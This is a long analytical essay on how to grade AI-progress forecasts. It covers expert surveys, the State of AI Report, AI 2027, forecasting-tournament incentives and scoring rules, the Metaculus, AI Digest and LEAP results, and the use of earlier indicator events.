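Armstrong and Sotala looked for signs of poor judgment that did not depend on the outcome. Predictions often differed by fifty years, so many had to be badly wrong. About a third placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. If people in 1970 and people in 2010 both say it is twenty years away, at least one group is mistaken. The researchers also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions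 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, turned out to be the result of a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for expertise. The column they seem to have used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or an argument. Some people, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

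Armstrong then repeated part of the analysis with people sorted by field. The share who put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The groups are small, but they clearly look different. Grace could find the error only because the data were public, which is a good reason to publish every grade with its forecast.

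The method used to turn loose statements into dates also affects the results. AI Impacts points out that Armstrong's midpoint rule can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the year by which each person implied AI would more likely than not exist, and got a median of 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's rule.

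A grader can avoid much of this by studying a few predictions closely. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field. Case studies can explain why a forecaster went wrong, but five famous examples aren't enough to estimate how often that happens.

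### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys also ask about narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. Many of these have happened, so their predicted dates are easier to grade than those for human-level AI. Alexander graded 32 milestones from the 2016 and 2022 surveys in early 2023, with the help of three judges.

The 2016 group did well by Alexander's count, placing six milestones too early, six too late, and the essay in 2023, which was exactly right. But that count mixes milestones that were already due with ones that weren't, and a milestone that isn't due yet can have happened early but can't yet be late. A fairer check uses only the milestones with a 50% date of 2023 or earlier, about half of which should have happened. Alexander's table has eleven of these, and five had happened, so the 2016 group still looks good.

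Forecasts can be accurate on average but far off in particular areas. Planned Obsolescence notes that game-playing and robotics advanced more slowly than the 2016 group expected, while language and programming advanced faster.

No milestone in the 2022 survey could be late in 2023, because the survey's earliest 50% date was 2024. Nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none later, which makes the 2022 group seem to have done much worse, but a group with perfect judgment would also have had some early arrivals and no late ones.

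Better evidence against the 2022 group is that eight of the nine arrived before the start of the group's 90% intervals. Even this needs some care:

- Three of the nine had happened before the survey, including an AI beating top poker players in 2019. The researchers had kept them in so that the questions would match those of 2016. They test whether people were following the news, not whether they could predict it.
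- Five came from a single product, ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey. The group had expected those five to take between four and ten years. This was a huge miss, but it is closer to one surprise than to five.

Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the group's predicted order of the milestones and the actual order. This suggests that, besides underestimating the overall speed of AI progress, the experts had little idea which tasks would be easy.

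He suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for an "easy" or "hard" problem, whatever year it is. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's 50% date moved three years later, about half the six years it would have moved if people had kept guessing the same number of years ahead. If he is right, the 2016 group may have been partly lucky that its habitual guesses matched the actual pace.

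The results also depend on the judges' decisions. Alexander counted transcribing accented speech and building a 3D scene from a video as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey, but not in his table for the 2022 survey. Had he counted both tasks as achieved in each table, the 2022 group's early arrivals would have risen from nine to eleven.

### A forecast of 2054 and a proof in 2026

The biggest known miss in these surveys is in mathematics. The December 2024 survey asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in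 November AI helped produce a machine-verified proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis.

A median of 2054 still allows some chance of success by 2026, so the forecast should be scored on that chance rather than on the 28-year gap. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by November 2026, when the Riemann proof arrived. That gives a Brier score above 0.9, where the worst possible score is 1. The actual probability depends on the rest of the distribution, and respondents who expected slow progress at first would have put it even lower.

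A good forecaster can give an event a 4% chance and still see it happen. But the survey's other answers about mathematics were also much too late, which strengthens the case against it. The 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals by 2066, and the 2022 group moved this to 2037. Todd, who was more bullish than most, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

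Looking back for someone who got it right is a poor way to find good forecasters, because when enough people make bold predictions, somebody is likely to be right. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting the progress in mathematics in July 2025, a forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but his other forecasts would show whether he is worth listening to next time.

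### The State of AI Report's 69 predictions

Each State of AI Report since 2018 has ended with predictions for the next twelve months, which the following report grades. This largely avoids the early-closing problem, because the report grades every prediction after about a year. It also leaves the original wording unchanged and publishes a short reason for each verdict.

Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The hit rate depends on how one treats the 13:

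| Treatment of partly right predictions | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 48% |
| Half right | 57% |
| Right | 67% |

The State of AI Report gave a partial grade to half of the ten predictions in the latest set. One was that the US Supreme Court would strike down an executive order by President Trump banning state AI laws. Trump issued an order against state AI laws, but the report found no such ruling. Another prediction, about opposition to data centres, also required an effect on the 2026 elections. The opposition became a campaign issue, but the report did not count that requirement as met.

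Lee notes that the report's stated principle is to grade a prediction on all its conditions, not just the easiest. A prediction with two conditions is false if either fails, so a strict grader would mark both of these predictions wrong. Half marks can show that a forecaster had the right general idea, but they also reward adding an easy condition to a difficult one. The authors do the grading themselves, and they advise readers to treat the partial grades with suspicion.

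Whether 48% is a good score depends on how hard the predictions were. Answering "no" to all 69 would have scored 52% under strict grading. But the authors deliberately predict unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing, and they reasonably argue that a forecaster who always expects nothing unusual would score well without being useful. Their 33 successes would be excellent if well-informed people had given each prediction a 20% chance beforehand, which implies about 14 successes, but poor if they had given each 60%, which implies about 41. Nobody seems to have collected such estimates, and the predictions have no probabilities attached, so neither skill nor calibration can be measured properly.

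Breaking the record down by topic doesn't help much. In an analysis of the 59 predictions made up to 2024, with half marks for partly correct ones, predictions about industry scored 75%, and those about geopolitics and investment each scored 38%. But geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, so one more success in either would have raised its score to 63%.

Many of the missed forecasts were right about the direction but too early. In 2023, the authors predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. They marked this as a miss, though they say it has since happened. Changing the grade would be a mistake, because a prediction without a deadline can almost never fail. But a grader could add a column for how late each event was, so readers can tell a forecaster who is usually six months early from one who predicts things that never happen.

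### Measuring reality against AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might develop until it becomes superintelligent. Its authors grade it by comparing the speed of real events with the speed of events in the story, because a scenario this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere and a single grade of right or wrong would be pointless. For example, a company in the scenario reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months. On this measure alone, events moved at roughly a third of the scenario's speed.

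The first full assessment, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified was much slower than predicted. The scenario predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%.

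The 65% depended on how the authors averaged the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors first averaged within each category, so that computing power counted only once. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%. The authors' choice is reasonable because computing power matters less than what AI can do, but fixing it in advance would have avoided any suspicion.

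In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, again depending on the choice of measures and averages. They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. Dropping those probably raised the figure, since SWE-bench had been one of the slowest measures. They had also dropped predictions about computing power, and doing so may have lowered the figure. So the rise from 65% doesn't show exactly how much progress had sped up.

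Outside graders have reached different verdicts on the same predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the SWE-bench forecast remarkably close because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in September 2025. It listed Claude Opus 4.1's score as about 80%, whereas the scenario's authors had used 74.5%. The higher scores probably came from letting the models make several attempts and choosing the best one. The scenario did not specify whether its forecast allowed this.

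Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, argued that even 65% was too generous. On the most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, progress was at only 17% of the predicted pace, while data-centre construction and benchmarks raised the average. AI Futures Project had explained that the low figure came mainly from a lower estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Todd's figures support this. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

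By November, the slowest measure had apparently become one of the fastest. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was now speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's August model had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4%, so either the model or the estimate is badly wrong. The low end of METR's range for Anthropic's total speed-up was 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that, the factor due to AI would be only about 1.2.

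It is also unclear what pace would count as a success. Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". It was Kokotajlo's most likely single outcome, but his median was a year later, and other authors' medians were later still. If the authors expected events to move more slowly than in the scenario, progress at 70–90% of its pace may mean that they were about right, or even too cautious, rather than too bullish.

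The pace is most useful for updating the forecast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, its Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. These dates assume that the scenario, which has been roughly right about the easy early stages, will also be right about the later ones. The authors acknowledge that some early successes were easy. One passage they marked as correct was already true when they published it.

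### Which forecasters were too slow?

Todd's October 2026 comparison is the broadest recent attempt to grade different groups against the same events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. Todd had forecast that AI would reach 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, well above the average for every group on the forecasting panel he had joined. AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

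Some of these forecasts were still open in October. The best score on a benchmark can rise before the end of the year but can't fall, so a forecast that was too low may already have failed, while one that looks too high still has two months to come true. Any comparison before the deadline is therefore biased against cautious forecasters. Todd partly allows for this by including his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue, which he thinks may be too high. The bias is too small to explain the largest misses, which were already wrong by a factor of two or more.

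Forecasters also underestimated AI in earlier years. In mid-2021, superforecasters predicted that AI would score about 13% on MATH, a set of school math contest problems, by June 2022, and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50%, according to Planned Obsolescence. Most forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were close, but Epoch AI found one large exception in Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Of the forecasters who explained their answers, some had not extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

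Todd and AI Forecast Ledger use different measures, so Todd's relatively kind verdict on company leaders need not conflict with the ledger, where several of the failed predictions came from them. In the ledger, a prediction counts as wrong if it hasn't come true by its deadline, even if it comes true soon afterwards, while Todd looks at how late it was. A leader whose predictions always came true six months late would have a hit rate of zero, but anyone who knew about the delay could still use the predictions to plan.

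## Running a forecasting tournament on near-term AI questions

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions under the same rules, and the organiser scores them once the outcomes are known. Contestants can't drop an embarrassing forecast afterwards, and they all face the same mix of easy and hard questions. But the organiser has to choose the questions, contestants, prizes and scoring rule, and a bad choice can make the results misleading or even reward dishonest forecasts.

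### Questions, dates and participants

Good forecasters read the resolution rules closely. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he answered 2% because of the prize's rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, accepts a solution only if at least two years have passed since its publication, so a solution published in 2026 can't qualify before 2028.

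OpenAI then announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Todd called his forecast of 7% "woefully off". But on Mayland's reading of the rules, the 2027 question will resolve "no", and Todd's forecast will get an excellent Brier score of 0.005. Someone who foresaw the breakthrough and answered 90% without checking the rules would score 0.81. An organiser who wants to learn about AI could instead ask when someone will publish a solution that mathematicians later accept.

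The organiser also has to decide what happens if the source of the answer disappears. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* quotes a LEAP question that relies on a future version of a St. Louis Fed study. If no such version appears, a panel of experts will choose a similar study. This gives the experts some discretion, but it is better than leaving the question without an answer, as happened with the AI Digest's question about persuasion.

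Starting figures need the same care. Another LEAP question, on the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide, listed 0.27% as the latest figure. Mayland noticed that this covered only the company Waymo, while the final answer would also depend on what Tesla, Uber and others chose to report.

A tournament can cover several horizons by asking about the same quantity at different dates, as LEAP often does. Forecasts for the early dates can be graded soon, and those for the later dates show whether skill lasts. But contestants have little reason to work on questions that resolve after the prizes have been awarded. Metaculus included such questions in its Forecasting AI Progress tournament and refused prizes to anyone who skipped them, though contestants could still answer them carelessly. It also announced $6,500 in prizes for essays on the long-term future of AI, which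 could draw on those forecasts.

Who takes part affects what the results can show. The AI Digest recruited mostly through X and its own newsletter, and half of its 421 forecasters expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Such a group will tend to score better in years of fast progress than in slow ones. LEAP recruits more broadly and reports each group separately. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

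### How prizes reward dishonest forecasts

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if contestants care about their expected score. Most tournaments give prizes to the top few, so contestants care about their rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Suppose Ann thinks an event has an 80% chance, Ben thinks 90%, and whoever scores better wins the only prize. If both are honest, Ann wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if it happens, so by her own estimate her chance of the prize rises to 80%.

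The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games told the organisers that he had modelled what his competitors would submit and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used a simulation to estimate how much forecasters can improve their chances of a prize by distorting their answers. They put a perfect forecaster, who knew the true probability distribution behind every question, into a five-question tournament with 30 others and prizes for the top three. The perfect forecaster won a prize 13.5% of the time when answering honestly, not much better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%.

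In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful contestants were skilled forecasters who randomly answered 0% or 100% on the question closest to 50%. Honest skilled forecasters reached the top five less often than unskilled ones, some of whom got lucky. Sempere and Lawsen found that the benefit of distorting a single answer shrinks a lot once a tournament has more than about ten questions. AI questions are so correlated that a tournament about AI probably needs many more than ten.

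Prizes also discourage contestants from sharing what they know. The Metaculus AI tournament offered $50,000, and after its first round the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each contestant. Sempere and Lawsen heard from one top-ten forecaster who said they commented less on Metaculus after realising it was better for them not to share.

One remedy is to divide the money in proportion to points. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that people in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting contest, shared $5,000 this way. This removes the big difference in prize money between finishing third and fourth, but Witkowski and colleagues point out that dividing by everyone's total still distorts forecasts slightly. Suppose Ann and Ben split a prize in proportion to 1 minus their Brier scores, and both believe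 an event has an 80% chance of happening. If Ben says 80%, Ann does best by saying about 70%, because if the event doesn't happen, Ben has few points and each of Ann's points earns her a larger share. Saying 70% raises her expected share only from 50% to 50.7%.

A lottery can remove the distortion completely. In the design by Witkowski and colleagues, each of n forecasters wins a single prize with probability

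(1 + own score − average score of the others) / n,

where a score is again 1 minus the Brier score. Ann can't affect the other scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which means being honest. Against Ben's 90%, an honest 80% gives her a 50.5% chance by her own estimate, and exaggerating to 100% lowers it to 48.5%.

However, the prize goes almost at random. To give skill more influence, the researchers propose running a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster then becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows. This version keeps people honest only if learning about one event wouldn't change their forecasts for the others. AI questions generally don't meet this condition, because one new model can change the forecast for every benchmark.

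### Scoring, combining and publishing the forecasts

Some scoring rules reward dishonesty even without prizes. Several forecasting platforms, including Good Judgment Open, averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. Suppose a question asks whether a company will announce some product within a year. A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of an announcement in the next two weeks and none after that. If the announcement comes, the question closes and those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of the score. The expected score from stating p during those weeks, and 0% afterwards, is

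0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.74. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore does best by saying 74%. Many questions about AI milestones can close early in this way. The remedy in Sempere and Lawsen is to give the two weeks the same weight in both cases, which makes 10% the best answer again. Metaculus already did this. Good Judgment told them that it knew about the problem and that its professional superforecasters used a platform with a proper rule.

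A plain average of Brier scores also encourages people to avoid hard questions. Someone who knows an event's true probability, q, and reports it has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q). If their average so far is 0.16, they should expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. Those are often the questions on which decision makers most need help. Requiring forecasters to answer every question, as Metaculus did, solves this.

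If organisers instead add up each contestant's lead over the rest of the crowd, they create a different problem, because copying the crowd's average forecast becomes a good strategy. That forecast always scores at least as well as the crowd's members do on average. For example, if half the crowd says 90% and half says 10%, a forecast of 50% scores better than the average of their scores.

For the same reason, organisers usually publish a combined forecast, such as an average or a median. But a bigger crowd isn't always better. Metaculus's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasters with ten professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best bots was 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind.

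Organisers can also use AI forecasters as a stronger baseline than a forecast of "no change". One won the summer Metaculus Cup, and others came second and fifth. An organiser can run such a system on every question at little cost and see whether the human experts improve on its forecasts.

Publishing every forecast with its date and exact question lets readers check summaries of the results, which can mislead. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's median expert expects AGI by 2050, but that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and the chance of AGI having arrived doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how a report presented a predicted share of votes as a probability. Good Judgment objected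 in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a blog post left out nuances in the full report.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned the 111 Forecasting AI Progress questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed how well Metaculus's combined forecasts had done on those 69.

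Each question had a numerical answer, such as a benchmark score, and forecasters gave a probability distribution over the answers. To look for bias, Prieto calculated the share of each distribution that lay below the true answer. For an unbiased forecaster, that share should be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the shares are mostly high, the forecasts were too low.

Across all 69 questions there was no sign of bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out:

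- Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks.
- They overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.
- They slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, though this could easily have been chance.

Prieto is cautious about concluding that AI gets better at tests faster than it affects the world, because some of the measures other than tests had little to do with AI. Some questions about computing power used a ranking of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

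The forecasts were only slightly more accurate than chance. Prieto used a version of the log score in which higher is better and spreading the probability evenly over the whole allowed range scores zero. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of them did worse than the even spread. Forecasts that were too optimistic were often far too optimistic. The true answer was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of the forecast distribution than between the 10th percentile and the median.

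The prize money doesn't seem to have helped. Top forecasters and AI safety experts had averaged 1.77 on the 11 questions with numerical answers in an earlier series of Metaculus AI questions. This comparison isn't a fair test of prizes, since the questions and the people were different. Prieto suggests that the tournament's questions may have been harder or attracted less careful work.

Prieto found no strong evidence that accuracy was worse at longer horizons, but the data were a weak test of this. The questions with the longest horizons had not resolved, so Prieto mainly compared horizons of under a year with horizons of about two years. The estimated effect of horizon on the log score was about zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit was a day, as seems likely, the interval includes a loss of 0.73 for each additional year of horizon, which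 is more than the forecasts' average lead over chance.

### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest opened its survey in late 2024 and asked for forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives these results for the questions with numerical answers:

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 matches a human expert's solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
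| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on every question except the one about public concern. It was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The correction to the OSWorld result after publication doubled the forecasters' error on that question, from 6.3 points to 12.6.

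The results for RE-Bench and FrontierMath are less impressive than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other leading models might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, the median of the answers given before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30% below the final result, and the median of those given afterwards was about 10% above it. The nearly perfect forecast of 40% came from combining the two groups. A separate question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), attracted only 15 forecasters, and at one point their median was 65.7%.

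The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of its own models' dangers. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

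The largest miss was on revenue, partly because the organisers' starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A December figure would have been about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the December figure. On this rough calculation, the old figure explains about 40% of the miss, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest.

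Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She thinks she simply multiplied the figure the survey gave her. She was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too pessimistic about revenue. Her errors were the opposite of the pattern in the Metaculus tournament and of the usual view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical usefulness.

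Forecasters could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of these ranges contained the answer, which is close to perfect calibration. The share varied widely by question, from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue. Only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

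The AI Digest is running the survey again for 2026, but the questions don't resolve until the end of the year. Cotra has published forecasts for the same date, and her revenue forecast already looks low. Her median for the three companies' combined annualised revenue was $110 billion, with a 60% range from $60 billion to $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. She also expected METR to report that an AI could complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything that long, so this forecast may be impossible to grade unless METR finishes its new tasks in time.

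### LEAP's results so far

LEAP's panel has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Since it began in June 2025, panellists have received a new set of questions roughly every month. They explain their answers and usually give several points of a probability distribution instead of a single number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth round, which LEAP had reached by the summer of 2026.

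Murphy and colleagues report that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A typical expert's range therefore understates the whole group's uncertainty. If both sources have a standard deviation of 10 points, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points.

Most of LEAP's questions are about later years, but some answers are already in, and on other questions the figure has passed the forecast or come close to it before the deadline:

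| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2025 | 4% (median expert) | 5.7% |
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Below 32% (most panellists) | 94% by September |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May |
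| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

These are not a fair sample of LEAP's questions, because forecasts that are too low are proven wrong first. But superforecasters and experts also underestimated benchmark scores in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so the direction of the errors is not surprising.

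The forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, failed fastest. LEAP asked the question between 20 November and 20 December 2025. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030.

Progress may have been a little less dramatic than this suggests. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. When LEAP asked its question, the top four models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The median forecast of 14% was about two problems, so solving three more than that was enough to meet the forecast for 2030.

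On a small test, the best score among several models is also more likely to be high by luck. Suppose ten models each have a 20% chance of solving any given problem. One model has only a 16% chance of solving at least five of 15 problems, but if the models' results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the ten will. The effect is weaker in practice because real models tend to solve the same problems. But luck doesn't explain everything. Todd gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight out of 15, though presumably from a different model or set of problems.

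A benchmark forecast can look reasonable while implying a very slow trend, as happened with the question about METR's 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings in about four years. That is about one doubling every three years, whereas METR's long-run trend is one every seven months. The two medians may come from different people, so it's possible that no single expert expected this. But an organiser who had made the calculation during the survey could have asked panellists why the forecasts implied such a sharp slowdown.

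### How LEAP's panellists changed their minds

In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first round about how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists gave a probability to each level of a ten-point scale by the statistician Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium"). The institute compared the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts or superforecasters, so changes in the panel could not explain any shift in the average.

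| Group | Average level in summer 2025 | Average level in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters shifted their forecasts about twice as far as the experts did and nearly caught up with them. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%.

Between the two surveys, 74% of participants moved by no more than one level, 15% moved up by more than one, and 11% moved down by more than one. Those who moved down saw the same nine months of news as everyone else, including benchmark scores well above the panel's forecasts. Lowering their answers could be reasonable if they think benchmark scores have little to do with AI's effects on society, or if their first answers were careless. Their written explanations should help to distinguish these cases.

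### Why some benchmark forecasts were far too low

A shorter horizon doesn't explain why some forecasts did better. The AI Digest's forecasters were nearly right about FrontierMath a year ahead, while LEAP's experts were badly wrong about LiveCodeBench Pro within weeks.

Percentages make different benchmarks hard to compare, because going from 90% to 95% may take as much progress as going from 30% to 50%. Odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, are often a better measure. A score of 35% means odds of 35 to 65, or 0.54, and a score of 82% means odds of 4.56, so the odds on Cybench grew 8.5-fold in 2025. The same calculation for the other benchmarks gives:

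| Benchmark | Growth in odds implied by the median forecast | Actual growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 3.0-fold | 8.5-fold |
| OSWorld | 4.6-fold | 8.2-fold |
| FrontierMath | 2.1-fold | 2.2-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.9-fold | 1.7-fold |

The forecasters expected Cybench and SWE-bench Verified to improve at about the same rate, but one improved five times as much as the other. All their forecasts implied between twofold and fivefold growth, while actual growth ranged from less than twofold to more than eightfold. They seem to have predicted the general pace of AI progress fairly well, but were much worse at predicting which benchmarks would improve fastest. If so, the FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. LEAP's LiveCodeBench Pro forecast fits this pattern. It implied a rise from one problem in 15 to 14%, which is 2.3-fold growth in odds, while GPT-5.2's score represented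 sevenfold growth.

Forecasters may also have extrapolated scores by adding percentage points, a mistake Todd admits to making. When a benchmark score is low, steady progress that takes it from 2% to 4% will next take it to about 8%, not 6%. The error grows with each doubling, so it is largest on new, very hard benchmarks, where scores start near zero.

The choice of forecasters also mattered. The AI Digest's readers predicted 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Most of LEAP's panel, answering more than half a year later, predicted less than 32% by the end of 2026. The AI Digest's readers were much closer, which could be because they understood AI better or because they generally expect fast progress. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, and they expected three times as much public concern about AI as there was. This suggests that expecting fast change explains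 at least some of their success, and a year of slow progress would be a better test of how much it explains.

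## Using earlier events as stand-ins for the outcome

Nobody can score a forecast for 2031 until 2031 is over. In the meantime, forecasters can look for a proxy event, an earlier observable event that is more likely to happen if the later outcome is coming.

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI will do most of the work of a typical accounting firm by the end of 2031. To find a proxy event, or indicator, they can imagine two versions of 2028, one in which this is about to happen and one in which it isn't, and ask what they would be more likely to see in the first. For example, a large firm might let AI complete ordinary tax returns while its staff check only a sample. Both outcomes of the event should be reasonably likely, and it needs resolution rules as careful as those for any other forecast.

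### How much an indicator is worth

Suppose the forecaster thinks a large firm will do this by 2028 with a probability of 90% if the outcome is coming and 40% if it isn't. The overall chance of seeing the indicator is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. The new probability of the outcome is then:

- 0.18/0.5 = 36% if the indicator appears
- 0.02/0.5 = 4% if it doesn't

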